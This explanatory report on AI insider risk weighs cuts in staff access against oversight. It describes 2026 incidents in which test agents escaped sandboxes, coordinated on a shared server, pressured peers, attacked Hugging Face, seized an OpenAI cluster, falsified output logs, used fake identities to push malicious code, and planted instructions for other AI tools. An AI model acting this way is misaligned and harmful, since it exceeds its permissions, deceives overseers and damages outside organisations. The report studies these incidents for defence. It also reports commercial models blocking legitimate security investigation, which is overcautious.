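In this invented example, better AI attackers could make the same cut in access reduce security risk much less, while the loss of oversight stays the same. A company would gain more security if it also closed the accounts of people who no longer needed to be on the network. With 300 people on it instead of 3,000, the chance that at least one provides a way in falls from 95% to 26%. Separating the research systems from the rest of the network would also help, without removing any reviewers.

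Some of the people with the broadest access are the security staff who would notice an intrusion. A company that cut its security team to reduce the number of insiders would become more like AISI's network, which the models broke into and which had nobody watching for intrusions. AI monitors might detect intrusions instead, but AISI didn't test any.

The setup error makes the test less realistic for an outside attacker but not for a company's own AI agents, which already work inside the network and have login details. Agents have also broken into systems outside tests. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network. If models succeed much more often from the inside, human recruits who can provide inside access will still be valuable to an attacker.

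### Measuring leaks and oversight together

No published experiment seems to have varied the number of people with access and measured both leaks and the quality of oversight. The experiments on review included no spies, and AISI's network had no staff.

A full experiment would be very expensive. If each person had a 0.5% chance of leaking, the risk of at least one leak would be 63% with 200 people and 39% with 100. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 64 simulated companies of each size, or 19,200 participants in total. They would also have to decide how many participants were spies, even though the real number of spies is one of the things they would most like to learn.

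A company about to restrict access could run a smaller test on itself. Before and after the change, it could plant harmless errors in its research code and count how many of them reviewers catch. At both points, it could also hire testers to try to obtain a fake secret from its staff and AI agents.

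## Incidents in which AI agents acted as insiders

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute attacked other organisations. No outsider had bribed or tricked the agents. The tests required them to have access to computers, and they used that access in ways the testers had not authorised. A company that replaces employees with agents needs to know how those agents will behave with insider access, and these incidents are some of the best evidence so far.

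### Which safeguards carry over from people

Organisations have long experience with employees who abuse their access. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) argue that some of this experience also applies to AI systems. Martin used to head the British government body that advises on protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They treat AI systems as insiders because organisations trust them with access, as they do employees. Like an employee, an AI system may be untrustworthy from the start or become so later, act under an outsider's direction, or collect permissions it doesn't need.

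Martin and Mercer sort safeguards into three groups. "Pre-trust" measures come before an organisation grants access, "in-trust" measures apply while the access lasts, and "foundations", such as governance and workplace culture, support both.

Before hiring people, an employer can check their identity, criminal record and debts. A model has none of these, but a company can check where it came from and what data it was trained on, and can test how it behaves. Testing a model is easier than vetting a person in one respect, because the company can quickly run far more tests than a person would tolerate. However, an update can change the model, so the company has to vet it again after each one.

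Monitoring transfers well from employees to AI agents, since a company can record everything an agent does. Martin and Mercer also suggest having models from different companies check each other, much as colleagues notice when someone behaves oddly. However, models that share flaws may miss the same things. Limiting access works for both people and AI systems. Employees often keep old permissions when they change jobs, and an agent could gain extra ones by persuading a manager that it needs them for its work.

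Loyalty and fear of punishment are much harder to apply to AI systems. An employee tempted to sell secrets may hold back out of attachment to colleagues or fear of prison. Martin and Mercer say it's unclear whether anyone can meaningfully hold an AI system accountable, so they would aim deterrence at outsiders who might try to subvert it. They also suggest that telling a model it is a happy and loyal employee might make it more trustworthy, but they cite no test of this.

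AI insiders can do harm in three ways that need different defences. An agent can exceed its task, taking steps nobody asked for because they help it reach a goal. An outsider can manipulate it. Or it can reveal restricted information to the wrong employee while doing what that employee asked. Limiting what the agent can access helps in every case. But training it to ignore an outsider's instructions won't stop it from exceeding its task, and a monitor that looks for break-ins won't detect an agent revealing restricted information in answer to an employee's question.

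### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest known incident began when agents went beyond their assigned task. In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can attack software. Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

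Many of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, reports that the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the server to send more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to fool the program that would score their work. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

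According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. By 19 July, agents had also taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents were trying to defeat, and that most of them already had the right answer.

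The agents' behaviour supports Martin and Mercer's doubts about deterrence. METR found that some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. Threatening to shut down an agent does little to deter it if it will end its own run to help its peers. The agents showed something like loyalty to each other. Of 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

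A few agents refused. One wrote in its reasoning that the break-in was clearly unethical and that it would not take part, and others acted to stop the transfer of private data. But OpenAI describes no case in which an agent that refused also alerted a person. An employee who found 700 colleagues breaking into another company could refuse to help and also call the security team. If a company wants agents to replace the check its staff provide, it has to give the agents a way to raise an alarm and train them to use it.

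Agents also pressured each other. One noted that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. An outsider who could post on the same board might also have been able to direct them.

Some agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had inserted false output. All the examples METR found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scoring program, not people. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler changes.

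### Who noticed, and what they did

Software raised most of the alarms, but people had to decide what the alarms meant. The table combines the two companies' accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Who or what noticed | What people did next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet | Leaders who handled the July alerts were still unaware of the board's existence |
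| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring | On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring, after agents had overloaded the server | Staff took the server offline and fixed several flaws, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| Around 13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | Staff shut the intruders out |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

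The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The staff who responded understood where the activity came from and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but they did not treat this as a reason to stop. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

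Some people had already seen the warning signs, so more reviewers would not necessarily have prevented this. OpenAI lacked a reliable way for those people to reach someone who understood the signs' importance and could stop the test. Martin and Mercer's "foundations" are meant to prevent this kind of failure. A smaller company might pass on such a warning faster, but it would also have fewer people likely to notice the signs.

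OpenAI monitors the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not do so in these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents described their plans openly. However, OpenAI improved the system with hindsight from this incident, so it might do less well on a different kind of incident. A day's warning also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June two weeks' warning had not been enough.

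Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a more favourable example of people and AI working together. A language model sorted security alerts and helped reveal the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but these blocked the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then used a downloadable model on its own computers.

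OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the activity, isolated its test machines more strictly and moved staff to work on security and alignment. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in every test or reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

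OpenAI also now requires staff to pause the activity that triggered a most-severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. To rule out a real problem, someone on call has to understand the research well enough to judge what an agent is doing. A company that no longer has such people could still follow the rule, but it would have to accept many unnecessary pauses.

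### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

On 28 July, security monitoring at AISI flagged unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and stopped all related tests within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* dates the start of the behaviour to 25 July, so it had gone on for up to three days.

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These counts don't give reliable rates, because some later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

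Unlike OpenAI's agents, these had not escaped from a sandbox. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

In the most serious case, the agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve its code. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it safely in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

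People outside AISI prevented this harm, and next time an agent might target a project that merges changes without a second person's review.

AISI has since begun to add monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It now requires testers to justify internet access and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

### Attacks through AI coding tools

Attackers outside a company can also use its own AI tools against it. In August 2025, the developers of Nx, a tool for building software, disclosed that attackers had published malicious versions of it. On computers with an AI coding assistant, the malicious code tried to make the assistant search for files containing secrets. The attackers stole access keys from many developers and used some of the keys to make companies' private code public.

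The attackers needed a developer to install a familiar tool on a computer with useful files, but they did not need to recruit an employee or know who had valuable access. Employing fewer developers would reduce the number of such computers, but agents install software too, and a company that runs thousands of agents may install more than before. Giving each agent a temporary machine with no lasting passwords would protect the company better than cutting staff.

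In the AISI incident, the agent that had exceeded its task also planted instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to find and follow them. These attempts failed, but they show that an agent that exceeds its task could also become the outsider that manipulates a company's agents.

No agent in the July incidents revealed restricted information to the wrong employee, and RAND's coding-assistant example of such a leak is hypothetical. The closest event in the OpenAI incident occurred when a GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied a few rows of a private Hugging Face dataset into a public one. This exposed the data to everyone, and no colleague had asked for it. Leaks to the wrong employee may still be common but unreported, because they have no outside victim and the employee who receives the information may not realise that it was restricted.

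### Whether exposure fell or moved

These incidents don't directly show what happens when a company replaces people with agents, because OpenAI and AISI would have used agents for such tests however many people they employed. But OpenAI's case shows that restricting human access to a model is not enough to protect a company's secrets. OpenAI says that only a small number of its staff used the research model behind most of the attack. That limited the risk of human misuse, but the model's agents still obtained secrets from OpenAI's systems and copied at least one important key to an outside site, where an adversary might have found it.

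The security risk in this case came from the server and login details that the agents shared. OpenAI found no harm to customer data and did not mention any theft of model weights in its account. But a spy who gained control of those agents would have had a way into the company's research systems without recruiting anyone.

The number of agents matters even if each one rarely misbehaves. If each of 20,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. By comparison, a group of 100 people has a 63% chance of including a spy if each person has a 1% chance of being one. An agent that finds a way out can also tell the others, as happened at OpenAI.

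Safeguards can change this calculation much more than headcount can. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If that reduced the chance per agent to one in a million, the chance of at least one escape would fall from 86% to 2%. The escape figures are invented, and OpenAI measured the hundredfold reduction itself, on a test it designed after the incident. But the reduction suggests that agents with normal safeguards may be much safer insiders than those in the July tests. Companies will still need to test models without safeguards, and those tests need the strictest isolation and monitoring.

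### Incidents that stay hidden

The known incidents are probably not typical. They came from cybersecurity tests, in which testers remove some of the usual restraints on capable agents and tell them to attack something. Agents that do ordinary research may behave better, but they may also do harm that is harder to recognise, such as falsifying experimental results.

The agents in these incidents were also easy to notice. OpenAI's overloaded a server, and AISI's triggered the alert by sending traffic through a network that people use to hide their identity. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, an earlier article by Martin and Mercer, had predicted in January 2025 that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones. These agents were in some ways easier to study than a human spy, because they had written down their reasoning. An agent that concealed its reasoning and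 took only what it needed might not appear in the public record.

Several organisations found more incidents when they looked for them. OpenAI (2026) reported on 28 July that its review had found that its models accessed a few accounts on other services during other tests. Chan and colleagues cite a report from the same month in which Anthropic investigated three incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. AISI is also checking its past tests for similar behaviour. The cluster of reports in summer 2026 may therefore reflect more searching as well as more misbehaviour.

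Companies also influence what outsiders learn. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents during training, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The account of who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, therefore comes only from OpenAI. METR says OpenAI was very forthcoming and that no redactions were important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also says it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

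The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read most of this evidence themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the agents had lied about the evidence, but was not confident that it would have noticed any lies. It also said it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help.

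## Proposals for limiting access while people still check the work

Anyone who reviews a company's most sensitive research could also leak it. Suppose 100 people have privileged access and each has a 0.5% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one of them is compromised is then 39%. Adding ten outside auditors with the same access and individual risk raises that to 42%. Most proposals for keeping people in charge of automated research either add people or keep people the company could have shut out. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the reviewers have to see and how much they find.

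### What reviewers need to see

The rise to 42% assumes that auditors get the same access as staff, but many checks require much less. Someone studying how agents behaved can read their logs on a company computer without being able to copy the model weights. When METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's agent monitoring in the summer of 2026, OpenAI escorted both on site and lent them devices that never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot*. The researchers could have remembered parts of the internal code they read, but they had little chance of taking a file as large as a model.

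Reviewers can also study a model without having a copy of its weights. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought.

A company can also withhold the secrets that matter least to the review. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR employees now working inside Anthropic have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. The architecture would be valuable to a rival, but METR can probably judge most of Anthropic's claims about risk without it.

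Giving each auditor access to only part of the research also reduces the expected loss from leaks. Suppose a company divides its secrets equally among ten compartments, and each auditor has a 0.5% chance of being compromised and could then leak everything they can see. Ten auditors with full access would add an expected loss of 5% of the secrets. Twenty auditors who each see one compartment would add only 1%, but none of them could check how the compartments interact.

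The auditors' employer also has to protect what they learn. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR describes sorting information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", so that only some of its staff know what a company has shared. METR does this mainly to prevent leaks in conversation and through its computers, but it also limits what a disloyal employee could pass on.

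These arrangements are least effective when a reviewer has to understand a secret in order to judge it.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits in October 2026 to find out whether a company's staff understand the research they approve. The auditors examine the people responsible for a piece of work as well as the work. The audits require auditors to understand the company's secrets.

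Auditors first learn how the company's systems and methods work, which Bodkin and colleagues expect to take about two weeks. They then follow its experiments, code changes and planned releases, and select a contribution to audit, such as a new training method or a finished experiment with its conclusions. The contribution might include the work of hundreds of agents. The auditors can select it at random, because it is important, or because the records suggest that nobody looked closely at what the agents produced. They prepare their questions before telling the team about the audit, and meet the team soon afterwards so that it has little time to cram.

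The meeting is like an oral exam for a doctorate and might last up to 90 minutes. The team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must understand the design, the code and the research process thoroughly, and know the results well. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does if nobody in the field can. They can divide this knowledge among themselves, as long as at least one of them understands each important part.

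The auditors then give one of three grades:

- A pass means that they found no important gap in the team's understanding.
- A conditional pass gives the team a deadline to fill a less serious gap.
- A failure pauses development of the contribution and any release that depends on it, including releases for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem.

The grade depends on what the team understood when it approved the work, so answers learned just before the meeting shouldn't count. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the company faces the same restrictions as after a failure until the meeting is held. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the pause normally continues during the appeal. Managers are not allowed to punish individuals for a failure,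 since that would encourage people to hide what they don't know.

The automatic pause is the main difference from the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish. Neither company has proposed a level at which it would slow down.

The audits would also limit how far a company could cut its staff. Suppose its research has 200 important parts and one person can maintain a deep understanding of four. The company would need at least 50 people to pass every audit, and 100 if it wanted a second expert on each part in case the first one left. If a company kept failing audits after withdrawing people's access, that would be evidence that it had withdrawn access from too many people.

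### How many audits are enough

Auditors can't examine every contribution, so they take a sample. The calculation has the same form as the one for spies. Let *f* be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. If the outcomes are independent, *k* contributions chosen at random all pass with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

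If each audit has a 25% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 17 audits is 1 − 0.75^17, or about 99%. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a modest number for three months.

| Share that would fail | Chance that 17 audits find a failure | Audits needed for a 90% chance | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 83% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 99% | 9 | 17 |

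A small sample is enough because the audits look for a widespread loss of understanding. Like random checks of agents' records, they would probably miss a single act of sabotage.

A clean result is also less reassuring than it may seem. Even if 16% of contributions would fail, all 17 audits would still pass about 5% of the time. Auditors will also make mistakes. If they recognised only half of the failures, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and the chance of finding at least one failure would fall from 99% to 90%. Choosing suspicious contributions should improve the odds of finding a failure, but the results would no longer show how common failures are, so some audits need to be random.

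The proposal is untested, and Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot in which two auditors spend three months on at least 22 audits, with no binding pauses. They estimate that the pilot would take auditors about 1,000 hours and staff 150 hours, not counting the time to train the auditors and set up their access. Even 1,000 researchers together work about 500,000 hours in three months, so the meetings would take very little of a company's research time. Pauses could be far more disruptive if a failure held up a major training run.

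If a pilot found no gaps in understanding, staff might understand their work, or the audits might miss the gaps. Auditors could partly settle this by also questioning a few volunteers about work they had no part in. If the volunteers passed too, the test would be too easy.

### What auditors cost in security

Adding two auditors with full access would raise the chance that at least one person is compromised from 39% to 40%, and adding ten would raise it to 42%. In return, if staff did not understand a quarter of the research, 17 audits would almost certainly reveal it.

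Suppose there is a 20% chance that a serious lack of understanding exists, and that any compromised person leads to a serious theft. Ten auditors would then add three percentage points to the risk of theft and have about a 20% chance of revealing the problem. The audits are worth the added risk if revealing the problem would prevent more than about 15% as much harm as a theft would cause. If each auditor had a 2% chance of being compromised, four times the rate for staff, the added risk would be 11 points and that threshold would rise to about 55%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a few well-vetted auditors are probably worth the risk for a company that acts on what they find.

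Replacing auditors regularly increases the security risk because more people gain access. Bodkin and colleagues want different people to audit a team over time, so that nobody gets too comfortable. If ten new auditors replaced the previous ten every six months, 40 would have had access within two years. Counting the 100 staff as well, there would be a 50% chance that at least one person was compromised. The company could limit this risk by moving the same auditors between teams, although each auditor would then learn more of its secrets.

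Good auditors are attractive targets for spies. Bodkin and colleagues expect them to be as qualified as experts in the subject, so they could recognise the most valuable ideas and explain them to someone else. Using internal auditors who already had privileged access would not increase the number of people with access, but they would be under more pressure to let a planned release go ahead.

### Safeguards that weaken in ordinary use

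Auditors who test only what staff understand could miss other ways oversight fails. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a typical AI company whose coding agents can change its code. They used three methods developed for industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where accidents can happen even when every component works.

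The first step was to work out from published safety frameworks and regulations who was responsible for what. This revealed about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the documents don't specify who has the power to pause or restrict agents, or who keeps the rules for access controls up to date. They name someone who can expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who can reduce it. Companies may have assigned these jobs privately, but outsiders can't check.

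OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, which illustrates why it matters who can stop an agent. For a government AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that both technical staff and leaders be able to trigger an emergency pause. She also points to a US system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

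Carlucci and colleagues next looked at how a correct decision could fail. Someone might rightly decide to shut down an agent, but too late, because an alert sat in a queue or the decision needed several approvals. Adding reviewers wouldn't fix this, and requiring more approvals could make it worse.

Finally, they considered how normal work could weaken the safeguards over months, and found four ways:

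- Staff grant exceptions to access rules, remove monitoring rules that rarely find anything, and keep the same review process as the amount of code grows. Each change seems reasonable, but they all weaken control.
- The company starts using a new model while its monitors are still set up for the old one.
- Agents write more of the tests and documentation, which then become the standard for judging later code by agents.
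- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and checks whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging it independently.

Accumulating exceptions threaten security as well as oversight. At the NSA, the number of privileged users rose again after the agency had supposedly cut it, and the same could happen with agents' permissions. Showing reviewers the code before the explanation may be an easy, partial remedy for the problem with explanations.

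The study identifies possible problems but does not establish how common they are. Carlucci and colleagues pieced together its typical company from public documents and did not observe anyone at work. They used AI systems to suggest some of the problems and note that other analysts might have produced a different list.

One proposal is for companies to track how their safeguards perform over time, for example how quickly staff respond to alerts, how much agent-written code each reviewer has to handle, and how many exceptions to the access rules exist. Because a list of every exception would also help an attacker, companies would publish totals and give the details to a designated auditor in confidence, so that only a few extra people see the sensitive data.

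### Requiring security and understanding together

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) asks companies for both strong security and human understanding. Its recommendations, which include two deadlines, came from a two-day workshop with 20 experts from several countries.

When AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering, its staff should still thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and establishes that they are safe. The company should also be able to detect agents that use large amounts of computing power for unauthorised purposes, such as training a model nobody asked for. In the paper, a company has reached this point when losing its agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic may already be close. If AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast,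 losing AI would reduce its pace by about 40%, and losing half its researchers might not slow it much more than that.

The other deadline comes when agents could quickly develop catastrophic abilities with little computing power or human help. By then, a company should be able to protect its critical software from well-funded attackers, human insiders and its own AI systems. It should also promptly tell its government about any catastrophic risks that emerge from the research. Clymer and colleagues expected most such safety measures to take more than two years to prepare, so a company that started when the paper appeared would not be ready before 2027.

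They also advise companies not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence unless there is a compelling reason to trust those systems. This rules out the easiest way to reduce the number of human reviewers. However, a small group could understand the safety-critical details if it had enough time and the work was well documented, so hundreds of people would not need to see everything.

### Measures that bear on both effects

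Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how much AI research has been automated and how this affects progress and oversight. Four of them could also help show whether a company has become more secure. The security column in this table is an interpretation of those measures.

| Measure | What it could show about security | What it could show about oversight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers, by team and seniority | Roughly how many people could leak research | How many people could review it | Changes for other reasons, such as funding, and doesn't show who has access |
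| Actions AI systems may take, and the approval each needs | What a compromised agent could do | Which actions need no human review | Needs regular updates from every team |
| AI's role in major decisions, such as starting a large training run | Which decisions an attacker could influence by manipulating a model | How much people still decide | Relies on staff to judge AI's role honestly |
| Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Whether agents are acting as hostile insiders | How much oversight the agents need | Misses any attempt that nobody detects |

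Records of headcount, agent permissions and sabotage attempts are more useful together. Suppose a company goes from 2,000 researchers to 500 while its agents gain permission to change training code without approval. Headcount alone would suggest better security, but the list of permissions would show that the company had given some of the access to agents. If sabotage attempts then rose, the company might face a greater insider threat than before. A fall in reported attempts would be harder to interpret, because agents might have become more trustworthy or better at hiding sabotage.

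Companies could collect some of this information easily. Personnel departments already know how many people work on each team, and a company could ask about AI's role whenever someone signs off on a major training run. Publishing the information is harder. Chan and colleagues consider information about major decisions highly sensitive because it could reveal a company's strategy, while reports of sabotage could expose weaknesses. They suggest that governments collect such figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect each company's secrets but could hide one company with unusually poor oversight.

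### What binds companies now

Of the three main state laws on advanced AI, only California's SB 53 is in force. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. The frameworks must cover how developers protect unreleased weights and the risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those internal risks. Carlucci and colleagues could not tell from public documents who at a company was responsible for the assessments or the summaries.

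New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is small for companies of this size. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

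Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that requires evidence that the people responsible understand the work before development continues. A company could therefore publish a framework and report every incident on time while its researchers approved code they had never read. Zvi Mowshowitz worries that companies could satisfy laws requiring such frameworks and reports without changing much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy.

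SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but its specific protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer outside those roles who notices a problem may have to rely on more general laws. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that federal protection for AI whistleblowers could win large majorities in both parties. Such laws do little for staff who can no longer see the research.

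A company may also treat contact with outside reviewers as a leak. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

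Security commitments tied to automated research are mostly voluntary. Google DeepMind's framework recommends stronger protection for models that can automate research. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of the weights, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Dozens of its technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are due to follow. The company is moving these people from building models to checking them instead of removing their access.

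### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies voluntarily give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access to check whether the companies follow the safety practices they claim to, The Indian Express reports. On 30 November, he proposed five principles for legislation, one of which would require such evaluators inside AI companies. The others are mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps develop the next one, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, who considers this approach too weak and wants to ban AI that people can't control.

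A waiting period could make a small group of reviewers more effective. If 50 people each reviewed for 40 hours a week, they would have 4,000 hours in a 14-day wait and about 17,000 in a 60-day wait. Anthropic plans to try 14 days. The company wouldn't have to give anyone else access, but rivals might use the time to catch up.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can remove confidential details. METR is at the highest level, with similar publishing rights and access close to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed.

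OpenAI made agreements with four evaluators in November, but on narrower terms. Apollo Research will have six people working at the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz says the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages and may speak only to certain people, which he considers far short of the access Sam Altman promised. The three dismissed researchers also think these terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

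Companies limit access partly because they fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two safeguards under discussion, which are having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Both would probably reduce leaks, but employees may speak less frankly to evaluators in front of a colleague. The second would also shrink an already small pool of experts and make it harder to compare companies.

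*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need to keep some of their work secret from the company they are evaluating. If the company can see everything they do, outsiders have less reason to trust the evaluators' independence or results. For example, a company that knew the questions for a comprehension audit in advance could prepare its staff. It might be enough to record which files an evaluator opens and let a security team check the record only if it suspects a leak.

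Even without redactions, readers may have to trust the evaluator. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this section of Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, some of which METR had seen.

Outside evaluators are harder to trust when the companies they assess choose them and sometimes pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly funds the evaluation work of Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and that Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Evaluators have argued in an open letter that they should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Even without payment, a non-profit that publishes harsh findings might not be invited back.

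There also need to be enough evaluators. In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell contrasts METR's six researchers with the teams of resident examiners at large banks, which have rotating staff and decades of procedure. If each person with full access had a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 41% with 100 Anthropic staff and six evaluators, and 55% with 100 staff and 60 evaluators. At that scale, limiting each evaluator to the systems they were checking would matter much more.

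Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection for auditors' independence would be a law requiring companies to accept auditors they did not choose. A company could then no longer replace an auditor who had paused its work. It would also have less control over who saw its secrets, so whoever appointed the auditors would have to vet them for security as well as expertise.
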